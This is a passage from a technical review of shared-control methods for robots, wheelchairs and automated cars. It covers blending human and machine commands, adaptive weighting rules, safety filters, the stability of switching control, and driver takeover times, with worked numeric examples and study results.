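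His alternative is a joint probability distribution over the paths of the person, the machine and any people moving nearby. A combination scores highly if the person is likely to intend their path, the machine's path is safe and efficient, and the two paths agree. The machine follows its path from the highest-scoring combination. If the person's command is taken as exact, the score for a heading x is, in simplified form:

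score(x) = safety(x) × exp(−(h − x)² / 2γ)

Here h is the person's heading, safety(x) is the machine's rating of heading x, and γ sets how far the machine may depart from the person's command.

In the obstacle example, suppose that safety(x) has a peak at 20 degrees on each side, each with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and that the peaks are weighted 60 to 40 in favour of the right. Let γ be 100, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the person steers 20 degrees left, the left-hand peak ends up about 1,000 times as high as the right-hand one, and the vehicle goes left. If the person only drifts 5 degrees left, the left-hand peak is still about 4 times as high, and the vehicle steers 18.8 degrees left. An equal blend of that drift with the machine's best route would steer 7.5 degrees right and hit the obstacle.

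Once the vehicle is going left, the 18.8 degrees is a linear blend of the person's 5 and the machine's 20, with w = 0.08. Trautman proves that his method reduces to linear blending when there is only one good route and the method treats the person's command as exact. Averaging two commands is fine when they follow versions of the same route, but can be disastrous when they follow different routes.

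The disadvantage is that the output can switch suddenly between routes. In this example, the switch happens at 1.1 degrees left, where a slight hand tremor would change the output by about 37 degrees. A real system would need some way to stay with a route once it had chosen one.

Trautman also objects to using the person's command to infer the goal and then averaging that command in again, because this counts the same evidence twice. A designer could reduce w to compensate, but it is unclear by how much. His paper has proofs but no experiments. It shows that linear blending is worse if the machine's model of the person and the surroundings is right, but it does not show how well the alternative works with a poor model.

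### Forces on a common handle

In haptic shared control, the motor acts like a spring that pulls the handle towards the machine's chosen angle. The person's arm acts like a second spring, pulling towards the angle the person wants. If friction and inertia are ignored, the handle settles where the two pulls balance:

angle = (k_h × θ_h + k_m × θ_m) / (k_h + k_m)

θ_h and θ_m are the angles that the person and the machine are aiming for, and k_h and k_m are the stiffnesses of the two springs, meaning how much torque each adds per degree. The result is a weighted average with w = k_h / (k_h + k_m), so the person raises or lowers w by tensing or relaxing their arm.

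Haptic coupling therefore doesn't remove the obstacle problem. If the person and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel stays pointing at the obstacle. If the person becomes twice as stiff as the motor, the wheel turns 6.7 degrees left, and if they let go, it turns 20 degrees right. But the person feels the conflict at once and can resist or give way.

How strongly a driver feels the pull depends on the motor. The one-second swerve experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues used weak and strong guidance. If the pull is proportional to the angle, a driver holding the wheel 20 degrees left while the motor aims 20 degrees right would feel about 4 newton-metres from the weak guidance and 13 from the strong. The stronger pull is easier to notice but harder to overcome, as it was in that experiment.

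The motor can also guide the handle along a path or keep it out of a forbidden region. Engineers call this a *virtual fixture*. Hagenow and colleagues describe fixtures that guide a surgeon's needle during suturing, and others that adjust over time when their guidance is wrong. But haptic coupling needs a motorised control, so it doesn't suit people who operate a robot through muscle signals or a brain interface.

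*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) combines the person's and the robot's commands in software. The robot follows a movement pattern that pulls it back to its original path after a disturbance, and the person's command acts as the disturbance. The designer sets no explicit weight, but the strength of this pull affects how much the person can change the path.

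### Using the human command as evidence

*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) uses the term *policy shaping* for designs in which the machine considers the person's command when choosing its own, but only the machine's command reaches the robot. Trautman's method works this way. Policy shaping is the reverse of advice, where only the person acts.

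*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies policy shaping to a vision-language-action model. The model generates a movement by starting with random noise and refining it in several steps. When the person uses the joystick, the software steers every step towards the joystick command. The resulting movement is plausible according to the model and close to what the person asked for. One setting, the assumed error in the joystick command, determines how close the movement has to be.

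In a test that involved putting a grape in a drawer, this method produced significantly shorter paths than linear blending. Song and colleagues explain that linear blending becomes ineffective when the model has several plausible movements and picks one that conflicts with the person's. Trautman made the same argument, and this result gives it some experimental support.

The main trial was less encouraging. Seventeen novices rearranged objects on a table, a task with five parts. They completed 96 per cent of the parts with the joystick alone, 91 per cent with Assistron and 14 per cent with spoken instructions alone. Assistron was also slightly slower than the joystick, taking 325 seconds compared with 306. But with Assistron they actively gave input for only 57 per cent of the time, and they reported less mental and physical effort. They also trusted it less than the joystick.

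According to Yousefi and colleagues, policy shaping generally takes more computation than blending, and people feel less comfortable with it even when it improves performance. Song and colleagues needed a faster implementation to cut their model's response time from 150 to 60 milliseconds.

A more basic limitation is that the person can only steer the machine towards movements that are already plausible under its model. This is useful if the person is careless. Yousefi and colleagues report that their system for a tree-felling machine coped particularly well with noisy, uncooperative input. But if the person correctly chooses a movement outside the model's repertoire, the same limitation prevents them from carrying it out. Song and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and returning to direct control.

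### Helping before the goal is clear

Methods that first predict a person's goal and then help them reach it can't do much until the prediction reaches a high enough confidence level. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues tested this in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), where people used a joystick to direct a robot arm to pick up a bite of food. A blending method of this type took an average of 29 seconds to reach the confidence level needed to help, and helped for only 31 per cent of the time.

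Their alternative chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals:

choose a to minimise Σ p(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

Here p(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g is the total cost of reaching g if the robot makes movement a now, given the current state x and the person's command u. The cost might be distance or time.

For example, suppose a robot is holding a fork 40 cm from a plate, with one bite of food 5 cm left of centre and another 5 cm right. Moving the fork 10 cm straight ahead brings it 9.9 cm closer to both bites, so the robot can help without knowing which one the person wants. Once the fork is directly between the bites, each centimetre towards one takes it a centimetre away from the other. If the person is equally likely to want either bite, moving sideways doesn't reduce the expected distance to the one they want. If there is an 80 per cent chance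 that they want the left one, moving 1 cm left reduces the expected distance by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 cm.

The method averages costs, whereas linear blending averages actions. If the costs include collisions, driving into an obstacle has a high cost whatever the person's goal, so the machine can rule it out.

Calculating the best movement exactly is impractical, so Javdani and colleagues use *hindsight optimisation*, which chooses each movement as if the true goal will be known at the next step. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the person wants, and relies on their continuing input instead. They also assume that the person has one fixed goal and acts without considering the robot's help. The robot updates the probability of each goal using only the person's commands, because otherwise its own movement towards a cup would count as evidence that the person wanted the cup.

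In both the feeding task and a simpler grasping task, people finished faster and used the joystick less with the new method than with blending. They preferred the new method for feeding but had no clear preference for grasping. An earlier study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), found that users had mixed opinions because they had to trade some control for speed.

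A system can also combine human and robot intentions at a higher level than motor commands. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* proposes a wheelchair that combines human and robot input to choose a nearby destination. This is meant to keep the chair responsive in cluttered spaces, where many systems take control away from the person at critical moments.

### Safety filters

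A safety filter passes on the person's command unless it would break a limit, and otherwise makes the smallest change that keeps it within the limit:

choose x to minimise (x − h)², subject to x being safe

If an obstacle blocks every heading within 12 degrees of straight ahead, a filter that picks the closest clear heading leaves a command of 20 degrees left unchanged and turns 5 degrees left into 12 degrees left. The filter doesn't need its own plan or an estimate of the goal. But if the person steers straight ahead, both edges are equally close, so the filter needs another rule for choosing a side or braking.

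A filter also has to act before the vehicle reaches a limit, since a moving vehicle can't stop instantly. A *control barrier function* does this by measuring the distance to the limit and restricting how fast that distance can shrink. For instance, the filter might cap the approach speed at half the remaining distance per second, which allows 2 metres per second at 4 metres from a wall but only 0.25 at 0.5 metres.

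Hagenow and colleagues found filters used in semi-autonomous cars, fast drones and wheelchairs. They also describe a haptic system that lets a robot move closer to obstacles when the person is paying close attention.

A filter can enforce only the limits it has been given, and it doesn't make the task itself easier. Javdani and colleagues point out that disabled people who operate a robot arm with a two-axis joystick can move only a few parts of the arm at a time and have to switch between modes to move the rest. They would still have to switch modes if a filter prevented collisions.

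### How to choose

A designer can begin by collecting pairs of commands that the person and the machine might reasonably give in the same situation, then simulating the midpoint of each pair. If the midpoints work as well as the original commands, linear blending is probably enough. This is likely when the person and the machine are following the same path and differ only in how precisely they follow it.

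The test should cover each part of the command separately. An arm's movements may average well, but an open and a closed gripper have no useful average. Zhou and colleagues therefore blended only the movements. On the real arm, after the person opened or closed the gripper, the robot could not reverse this for five seconds.

If some midpoints between the two commands are bad, the choice of how to combine them depends on whether the person can feel the machine's input and has time to respond. Haptic coupling through a motorised handle lets a person with a few seconds to respond notice a conflict and settle it. The machine has to settle the conflict itself if the person is using a keyboard, has a slow remote connection or has only one second to act.

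To help the person reach a goal, the machine needs to know something about it. If the goal is known, policy shaping can find a good route that also fits the person's command. If there are several possible goals, the machine can plan for all of them at once. But if the person may want something the machine has no model of, they should be able to override the machine, with a safety filter to catch dangerous commands.

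Designers can add a filter to any of these systems. The filter should check the final command rather than each input separately, because both inputs in the obstacle example would have passed.

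## Setting the weight from the state of the task

A person steering a robot arm across an empty table needs little help, but may need a lot when lining the gripper up with a small bottle. No fixed weight suits both moments, so many systems recompute w several times a second from something the machine can measure. This may be its confidence about the person's goal, the agreement between the two commands, its uncertainty about its own perception or training, the size of the person's input, or the distance to the nearest obstacle. The designer wants to know whose command is better at that moment, but none of these quantities measures that directly, and each can mislead.

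### Confidence in the goal

Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, built an early system of this kind for people with electrodes implanted in the brain. A decoder turned their neural signals into commands for a robot arm, but the commands were noisy, and grasping was very difficult without help. The person's share followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

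w = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(1 − I) + o))

The variable I is the machine's confidence in the goal, from 0 to 1. The constants a and o set the steepness and position of the curve, and keep w, the person's share of control, above a minimum chosen for each user. With a = 6 and o = 1.39, for example, the person has 99 per cent of the control when I is 0, 83 per cent when I is 0.5 and 20 per cent when I is 1. A separate rule raised w when the two commands differed greatly, so that the person could break away from the machine's command.

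Two people with tetraplegia used the arm to move blocks, and in one case a ball, onto a raised platform. Without assistance, neither completed any of 15 trials. With assistance, one completed 13 of 15 and the other 8 of 15. But the assistance also shaped the robot's hand and prevented it from closing too early, and no condition used a fixed weight, so the experiment can't show how much the sigmoid contributed. In these trials, the variable *I* was only a measure of how far the hand had moved along its approach to an object.

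More recent systems need less advance information. In Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, the robot finds the objects on a table with a camera on its wrist, then gives each one a score:

score = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × exp(−d)

Agreement ranges from −1, when the person pushes directly away from the object, to 1, when they push directly towards it. The distance from the hand to the object is d. The machine's share rises with the highest score but never exceeds 0.8, so the person's share, w, never falls below 0.2. Eighteen people tried the system and finished a simple pick-and-place task significantly faster than with the joystick alone.

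Both of these rules set the weight from a single leading goal. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, instead use the probabilities of all n possible goals:

w = −Σ p(g) log p(g) / log n

This is the normalised entropy, which is 1 when all the goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The software estimates the probabilities from the joystick and where the operator is looking on the screen. Twenty people used it to pick items out of a crowded container and took an average of 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two systems that set the weight by distance.

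Distance is a poor guide when objects are close together. The slowest system weighted every object by its distance, so it could pull the hand towards a neighbouring item or leave the operator to make the final alignment without help. The other comparison system had to know the target in advance and helped only near it. Neither used the eye tracker, and Genua and colleagues have not yet tested their own method without it, so the experiment is better evidence for helping early than for using entropy. Participants felt no more in control with the new method than with the 11.2-second system, and found the new method no less predictable.

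Entropy can also be fairly low when the machine still can't tell which object the operator wants. Suppose the operator has ruled out four of six objects, and the other two are equally likely. The formula gives w = log 2 / log 6 = 0.39, so the machine has most of the control. In Genua and colleagues' cost function, the machine's preferred position is then halfway between the two objects. Moving there may be useful from a distance, but not once the hand is close.

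### When the machine is confident but wrong

Most goal estimates compare only the goals on the machine's list. In the earlier example of Dragan and Srinivasa's model, every 10 cm of detour divided a goal's probability by about 2.7. Suppose the person wants a spoon that the robot hasn't detected, and their path would be a 30 cm detour for the cup and a 50 cm detour for the bottle. Both objects fit the path poorly, but the software gives the cup a probability of 88 per cent because the bottle fits even worse. A designer could add a "something else" option that becomes the most likely goal when all the others fit poorly.

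Belsare and colleagues tested this problem in a deceptive grasping task, where the hand had to pass between two objects to reach a target behind them. One system included only those two objects as possible goals. The hand was always close to one of them as it approached the gap, so the system assigned high confidence to a wrong goal. People did significantly worse with this system than with the joystick alone. None of them preferred it, and one thought the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". They rated their frustration with it at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 for the joystick and 2.1 for the camera-based system, which could detect the target.

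The 0.8 limit leaves the person a 20 per cent share, which isn't enough to reverse a machine that pushes in the opposite direction. If both push at full speed, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, or 60 per cent of full speed in the machine's direction. Belsare and colleagues credit the limit with letting people override the robot, but the person also needs to change the estimate. Pushing directly away from an object instead of towards it lowers its score by 0.6, which can raise w. This was difficult in deceptive grasping, because pushing forward through the gap also meant pushing partly towards each wrong object.

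Calibrating the probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, trained and calibrated a goal model on 1,968 recorded cursor movements. A model trained this way could still lead the controller to mistime its help, for example by backing off in narrow passages. The success rate was 81.5 per cent when they left the goal model unchanged and 94.9 per cent when they trained it further together with the rule that set the weight. Calibration treats wrong guesses the same wherever they happen, but a wrong guess beside an obstacle can do much more harm than one in open space.

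A simpler remedy is to show people the robot's estimate of their goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people use the camera-based system with and without this feedback, given as either a box around the likely object on a screen or a spoken message. Every form of feedback made the estimate match the person's real goal more of the time and change less often. The estimation software was the same throughout, so the improvement came from how people steered. Also showing the probabilities of the alternatives gave no clear further benefit.

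### Agreement between the commands

Zhou and colleagues avoid estimating the goal. Their agreement rule uses only the angle θ between the person's command and the robot's:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(6 cos θ))

The person's share is 0.002 when the commands point the same way, 0.05 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0.5 at a right angle and 0.998 when they are opposed. It rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within about 22 degrees either side of a right angle, so the rule works much like a switch even though it is continuous.

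In the comparison with equal blending (w = 0.5) and takeover (w = 1), people put cups on plates and objects in drawers in a simulator. They also stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup with the real arm, which they watched through a webcam. They did each task three times with each rule and three times with the joystick alone, without being told which rule was active.

The agreement rule succeeded most often in simulation, and takeover on the real arm. The average times and workload ratings, on a scale where 100 is the most demanding, were:

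| | Time, simulation | Time, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 23.2 s | 42.4 s | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blend | 17.8 s | 34.4 s | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement rule | 20.3 s | 36.1 s | 31.1 | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 21.4 s | 37.8 s | 32.2 | 36.2 |

The equal blend failed more than half the time in simulation. It looks fastest, but the times include only successful attempts. With each of the three rules, people used the joystick for less than half of the task on average.

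Participants' preferences followed the success rates. In simulation, 7 of the 14 people ranked the agreement rule first and 6 chose takeover. On the real arm, 6 of 13 chose takeover, 4 chose the equal blend, 3 chose the agreement rule, and nobody chose the joystick alone. Adaptive weighting and takeover both kept the two commands from cancelling out in simulation, and these results give little reason to prefer adaptive weighting, which is more complicated.

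The choice of rule mattered less with an expert at the joystick. In one test, Zhou and colleagues moved the target object at least 15 cm from its position in the training data. The robot alone succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts, compared with 94 per cent for the equal blend and 93 per cent for the agreement rule. In ten harder simulated tasks, the expert succeeded slightly more often with the joystick alone than with any of the three rules, but took 46 seconds instead of 11 to 13. On the real arm, the only sizeable difference was in closing a drawer, where the agreement rule always succeeded and the equal blend did so in 80 per cent of attempts.

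Knowing whether the two commands agree doesn't tell you which is right. If the person trusts a robot that is heading for the wrong object and steers along with it, the rule gives the robot nearly all of the control. If a tremor pushes the joystick away from where the robot is heading, nearly all of the control goes to the joystick input, even though the person didn't intend it. This makes the rule a poor fit for the noisy brain signals in Muelling and colleagues' experiments.

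All three rules also apply a single weight to movement and rotation. If the person pushes the joystick left without touching the rotation control, takeover stops any wrist rotation the robot was making, because it treats the missing input as a command of zero.

### Three moments in a reach

Suppose a robot hand slides along a shelf between a cup and a bottle, and the person wants the cup. Positive speeds are towards the cup, and the top speed is 10 cm per second.

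- At the start, the software gives the cup a probability of 55 per cent. The person pushes at +6 and the machine at +10.
- Midway, the person has just backed up to avoid a glass, so the software is now 95 per cent sure that they want the bottle. The person pushes at +6 again, but the machine pushes at −10.
- Near the cup, the software is 98 per cent sure of the cup and moves in slowly at +3. The person's hand jerks, giving a command of −4.

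For the confidence rule, take Muelling and colleagues' sigmoid with the constants used above. There are two goals, so let I = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the likelier one. Midway, I is 0.9, which gives w = 0.31 and an output of 0.31 × 6 + 0.69 × (−10) = −5.0. The hard switch gives the machine full control once p exceeds 80 per cent. The resulting speeds, with w in brackets, are:

| | Start | Midway | Near the cup |
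|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rule | +6.1 (0.98) | −5.0 (0.31) | +1.3 (0.24) |
| Agreement rule | +10.0 (0.002) | +6.0 (0.998) | −4.0 (0.998) |
| Fixed weight | +8.0 (0.5) | −2.0 (0.5) | −0.5 (0.5) |
| Hard switch | +6.0 (1) | −10.0 (0) | +3.0 (0) |

The confidence rule does better than the fixed weight near the cup, where it mostly filters out the jerk. It does worse midway, because its confidence is misplaced. Even if the person pushed at full speed, the hand would move towards the bottle at almost 4 cm per second. The hard switch has the same strength and weakness, but both are more extreme.

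The agreement rule corrects the wrong goal at once but also carries out the jerk in full. It treats the two alike because the commands are opposed in both cases. A correction usually lasts longer than a jerk, so a system could distinguish them by limiting how fast w can change, but it would then respond more slowly to real corrections.

### The machine's uncertainty about itself

A machine can know exactly what the person wants and still be unable to do it. Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, set the weight from how sure a robot was about the position of the object in front of it:

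w = 1 if the total variance of the position estimate exceeds a threshold, and 0.5 otherwise

The threshold was the highest uncertainty found under normal conditions. Fifteen people used the system to grasp an industrial valve with a robot arm hanging from a suspended platform. When the robot's perception was working, all of them succeeded, taking an average of 62 seconds. With force feedback but no guidance from the robot, 93 per cent succeeded, taking an average of 149 seconds.

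Lee and colleagues then disrupted the perception with random noise. Everyone still succeeded, compared with 40 per cent of people using a version that ignored the uncertainty. But they simulated the failure in that version by shaking its guidance ten times a second with an amplitude of 10 cm. Steady guidance towards a point a few centimetres from the valve, with no sign of uncertainty, might be more dangerous.

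*BlenDAgger* measures uncertainty from gaps in the robot's training data rather than from limits in its vision. The software compares the current camera view with views from the training data and takes the distance to the tenth-nearest one. It scales this distance to between 0 and 1, then subtracts the result from 1 to get a confidence, C. The robot later trains on the blended corrections.

The confidence measure shows whether a situation is familiar to the robot, not whether the robot can handle it. In two of the five tasks, the robot began with a success rate of zero, so its confidence could be high in scenes where it always failed.

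### Combining agreement, uncertainty and input size

*BlenDAgger* combines C with S, the cosine of the angle between the commands, and M, the size of the person's input from 0 to 1:

w = 1 − f(S) × f(C), where f(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(v − M − 0.5)))

The machine gets a large share only if the commands agree, the situation is familiar and the person is pushing gently. If the commands agree perfectly and C = 0.9, a light push (M = 0.2) gives w = 0.16, while pushing halfway gives 0.87. In an unfamiliar situation with C = 0.3, even the light push gives 0.98. The software averages each new weight with the previous one to give the person time to react. It also calculates separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so the person can correct one without taking over the others.

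Input size therefore has a strong effect on w. This makes sense if people push harder when they want a faster correction. But they may also push hard because they are startled, as drivers apparently did when they fought the wheel in Bhardwaj and colleagues' swerve experiment. Someone with weak hands may be unable to push hard even when a fast correction is needed.

The main experiment compared this method with the usual one, in which the person has full control during a correction. Two of the system's developers provided the corrections over five rounds. The robots then worked alone, with these success rates:

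| | Trained on blended corrections | Trained on full-control corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real robot) | 50% | 15% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 70% | 40% |
| Preparing coffee (simulation) | 27% | 19% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulation) | 12% | 5% |
| Picking and placing (simulation) | about 90% | about 90% |

This is good evidence for blending, though the real-robot figures come from only 20 attempts each. It is weaker evidence for the adaptive weight. In a separate test on the coffee task, after three rounds, robots succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts with the full formula, 15 per cent with a fixed weight of 0.5, and 5 per cent with full human control. Versions that used only one of the three quantities scored 11 to 23 per cent. *BlenDAgger* attributes the improvement mainly to blending rather than to the exact rule. That seems reasonable, but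 the full formula scored highest, and one training run per variant may not be enough to settle the question.

The adaptive weight had a clearer effect on how quickly people regained control. With it, the robot typically took 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 1.15 seconds with the fixed weight and 0.15 seconds under full human control.

Fourteen novices also tried the system. They finished faster and spent less time correcting the robot than with full control, but did not report a lower workload. Blending made the measured transitions into and out of corrections 57 per cent smoother, yet the novices' ratings were evidence against any difference in how smooth the robot felt. Robots trained on the novices' blended corrections did better in three of four comparisons, though the gains were smaller than with experts' corrections.

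### Obstacles and contact

Farhadi and colleagues trained a neural network to set the weight, w, from the probabilities of all the goals, the robot's position and the distance to obstacles. There is no simple formula for w, but the person had more than 70 per cent of the control in open space or when the goal was ambiguous, and less than 20 per cent near obstacles and in narrow passages. On average, w fell from 0.72 at the start of a movement to 0.26 later.

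Twelve people used this system to steer a cursor around obstacles to a target. They succeeded in 98 per cent of trials, taking an average of 3.3 seconds. With a system that either intervened or did nothing, they succeeded in 93 per cent and took 5.1 seconds. Without help, the figures were 72 per cent and 8.4 seconds.

Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the machine's share should rise as the surroundings become more constrained. But they assume that help becomes more valuable in such surroundings, which is most of what they set out to prove. The assumption is reasonable when the machine has accurate positions for the obstacles and a good route around them, as it did in this experiment. If it has missed an obstacle or misjudged its position, the same rule takes control from the person just when they need it.

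Song and colleagues made almost the opposite choice for Assistron. Their vision-language-action model was good at reaching for objects but often failed to grasp or release them, so the system prompts the person to take over for those steps. A neural network estimates from the wrist camera's images whether contact is near. The system hands over only if the model is also about to open or close the gripper, which prevents a prompt each time the gripper passes an object. The person can also take over at any time by moving the joystick.

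In a simulated arm task, by contrast, Farhadi and colleagues' system gave the machine its largest share during grasping and release. Both designs can be right for their own robots. Mistakes are more serious near an obstacle or an object, but that doesn't mean the person or the machine is more likely to make them there. A designer needs to measure how often each fails at that stage before deciding whether to shift weight toward the person or the machine.

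### Letting people choose

Weights based on confidence don't account for how much help a person wants. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes a system that instead lets users change the weight at any point during the task. The system blends only the direction of movement. The joystick sets the speed, so letting go of it stops the arm unless the arm is already very close to the goal.

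Giving people this choice can reduce performance. When participants in Farhadi and colleagues' cursor experiment set the weight themselves, they succeeded in 87 per cent of trials, 11 percentage points less than with the learned rule but 15 more than without help. Three of the 18 people in Belsare and colleagues' 2025 study preferred to use the joystick without help in every task, including one where a system that knew all the possible goals was available.

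Zhou and colleagues found the same preference in a man with quadriplegia who had a lot of experience with robot arms. On the real arm, their rules reduced his task times by 15.5 per cent without changing his success rate. But he rated the workload at 37 to 44 with the three rules and 27.5 with the joystick alone, and he ranked the joystick alone first both on the real arm and in simulation. This was one person, and he might have come to like the blended controls with practice, since he had no training with them. Even so, designers of assistive robots should let users adjust the minimum weight or turn the assistance off.

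## Changing weights and switching control over time

A rule can set a sensible weight at every moment and still make a system behave badly, because errors carry over from one moment to the next. A person and a machine may each be able to steer a boat back on course, but in different ways. If control keeps passing between them, or if software blends their commands, one may amplify an error that the other was about to remove. People also need time to take over, and they may not notice that the weight has changed.

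### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Suppose a boat has a sideways offset x and a heading error y, in units that keep the numbers simple. With the person at the helm, the errors change at these rates:

x′ = −x + 10y and y′ = −y

The heading error fades by itself, but while it lasts it pushes the boat sideways. With the machine at the helm, the offset fades by itself but disturbs the heading:

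x′ = −x and y′ = 10x − y

As matrices, these are [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] and [[−1, 0], [10, −1]]. The only eigenvalue of each is −1, which is negative, so the errors eventually die out, but they can grow first. If the person starts with a heading error of 1 and no offset, the offset reaches 3.7 after one time unit and then shrinks.

Blending the two commands with a constant weight w averages the matrices, which gives [[−1, 10w], [10(1 − w), −1]]. The eigenvalues are now −1 ± 10√(w(1 − w)), and the larger one is positive for any w between about 0.01 and 0.99, so the errors can grow even if the weight never changes. With equal weights, the larger eigenvalue is 4, and the errors grow about 55-fold in every time unit.

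If the person and the machine instead take turns of length τ, each full cycle multiplies the errors by:

e^(−2τ) × [[1, 10τ], [10τ, 1 + 100τ²]]

The larger eigenvalue of the matrix on the right is e^(2s), where sinh s = 5τ. The errors therefore shrink from cycle to cycle only if s is smaller than τ, which means that sinh τ must be greater than 5τ. This requires turns of more than about 3.6 time units:

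| Length of each turn | Average change in the errors per time unit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 45 |
| 1 | × 3.7 |
| 2 | × 1.6 |
| 3 | × 1.1 |
| 4 | × 0.93 |
| 5 | × 0.80 |

Alternating control in very short turns is almost as bad as an equal blend, because the boat responds to the average of the commands. This averaging can also help designers. *Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems With Dwell-Time Constraint* (2024) shows that if some weighted average of the systems is stable, a suitable rule can stabilise them by switching between them with almost no dwell time.

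The boat is an extreme case. If the 10 in both matrices were less than 2, x² + y² would always fall whoever was steering, and no blend or pattern of switching could make the boat unstable. An engineer can look for a similar guarantee when designing two automatic controllers. That guarantee is harder to get when one controller is a person, because the engineer can only estimate how the person steers, and their steering may change with practice or tiredness.

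### Slowing the changes down

The simplest remedy is a rate limit on w. If w can change by at most 0.25 per second, a complete handover takes at least four seconds, and one noisy reading can't cause a jump. But someone who needs full control at once also has to wait. In the boat example, a gradual handover is worse than a sudden one, because the system is unstable at nearly all the intermediate weights. During a long, steady handover, errors would grow roughly 19-fold per time unit. Designers should therefore check that the system is stable at every weight it passes through.

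Smoothing causes a similar delay. Suppose the software updates w ten times a second, each time setting it to 90 per cent of the old value plus 10 per cent of the new target. A second after the target changes, 35 per cent of the gap remains. Stronger smoothing filters out more noise but lengthens the delay.

When control is handed entirely to one party or the other, setting separate thresholds for taking and returning control prevents repeated switches when a measurement hovers around one value. The machine might take control when its confidence rises above 0.8 and return it only when confidence falls below 0.6. Between those values, whoever already has control keeps it. But this means either party can be in charge in the same situation, depending on what happened earlier, which makes it harder for the person to guess who has control.

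A dwell time caps the number of switches directly, but at 30 metres per second, a car with a five-second dwell time could travel 150 metres in the wrong mode. Most designs therefore need an exception for emergencies. A strict minimum isn't always necessary, because Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching between stable linear systems is safe if it is slow enough on average. Their condition limits the number of switches in any period of length T:

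number of switches ≤ N₀ + T/τ

With N₀ = 2 and τ = 10 seconds, for example, control can switch at most eight times in a minute, but a few of those switches can come close together. This allows a quick takeover just after another switch.

The result doesn't hold for every nonlinear system. Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, gives an example in which each system is stable on its own but corrects small errors very slowly. Any fixed dwell time is too short once the error is small enough, so the switched system can circle its target forever.

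A designer can also add a penalty for switching. If the estimated risk is 0.30 in the current mode and 0.25 in another, a penalty of 0.10 keeps the system in its current mode. This is sensible if the difference will last a second, but over an hour the small improvement would easily outweigh the penalty for one switch. The rule should therefore compare the penalty with the expected benefit over the period until the next likely switch.

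### How long people need

When control passes to a person, the design also has to allow for the time they need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the event that required a takeover, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

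Comparisons within the studies show what makes drivers slower or faster:

| Difference between conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
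| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound come from five or fewer studies each. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

The *time budget* is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the driving. Drivers with a longer budget take longer partly because they have less need to hurry. The slowest mean takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how fast those drivers could have reacted. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites meta-analyses in which each extra second of notice added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. If each second adds 0.25 seconds, a designer must give drivers four more seconds of notice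 to leave them three more seconds after they take over.

Averages are also a poor basis for a time budget, because some drivers take much longer than the mean. The newest review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), covers 100 articles and includes an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, about 5 per cent of them would need more than 7 seconds, a budget that researchers commonly test. For the older drivers in the same experiment, the figure would be about 8 per cent. The situation wasn't urgent, though, so some drivers may have taken their time.

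Takeovers in real cars can look much faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Response times from test drivers who were already watching the road would be a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would respond.

### How much notice to give

Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget separately for each takeover:

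time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has left to deal with the situation after starting to steer or brake. In ten studies, the recommended budgets exceeded typical takeover times by an average of 6 seconds. This is weak evidence that 6 seconds is the right buffer, because in eight of the eleven studies the review lists, the researchers recommended the longest or only budget they had tested, or an even longer one. The 6-second average may therefore reflect which budgets the researchers chose to test.

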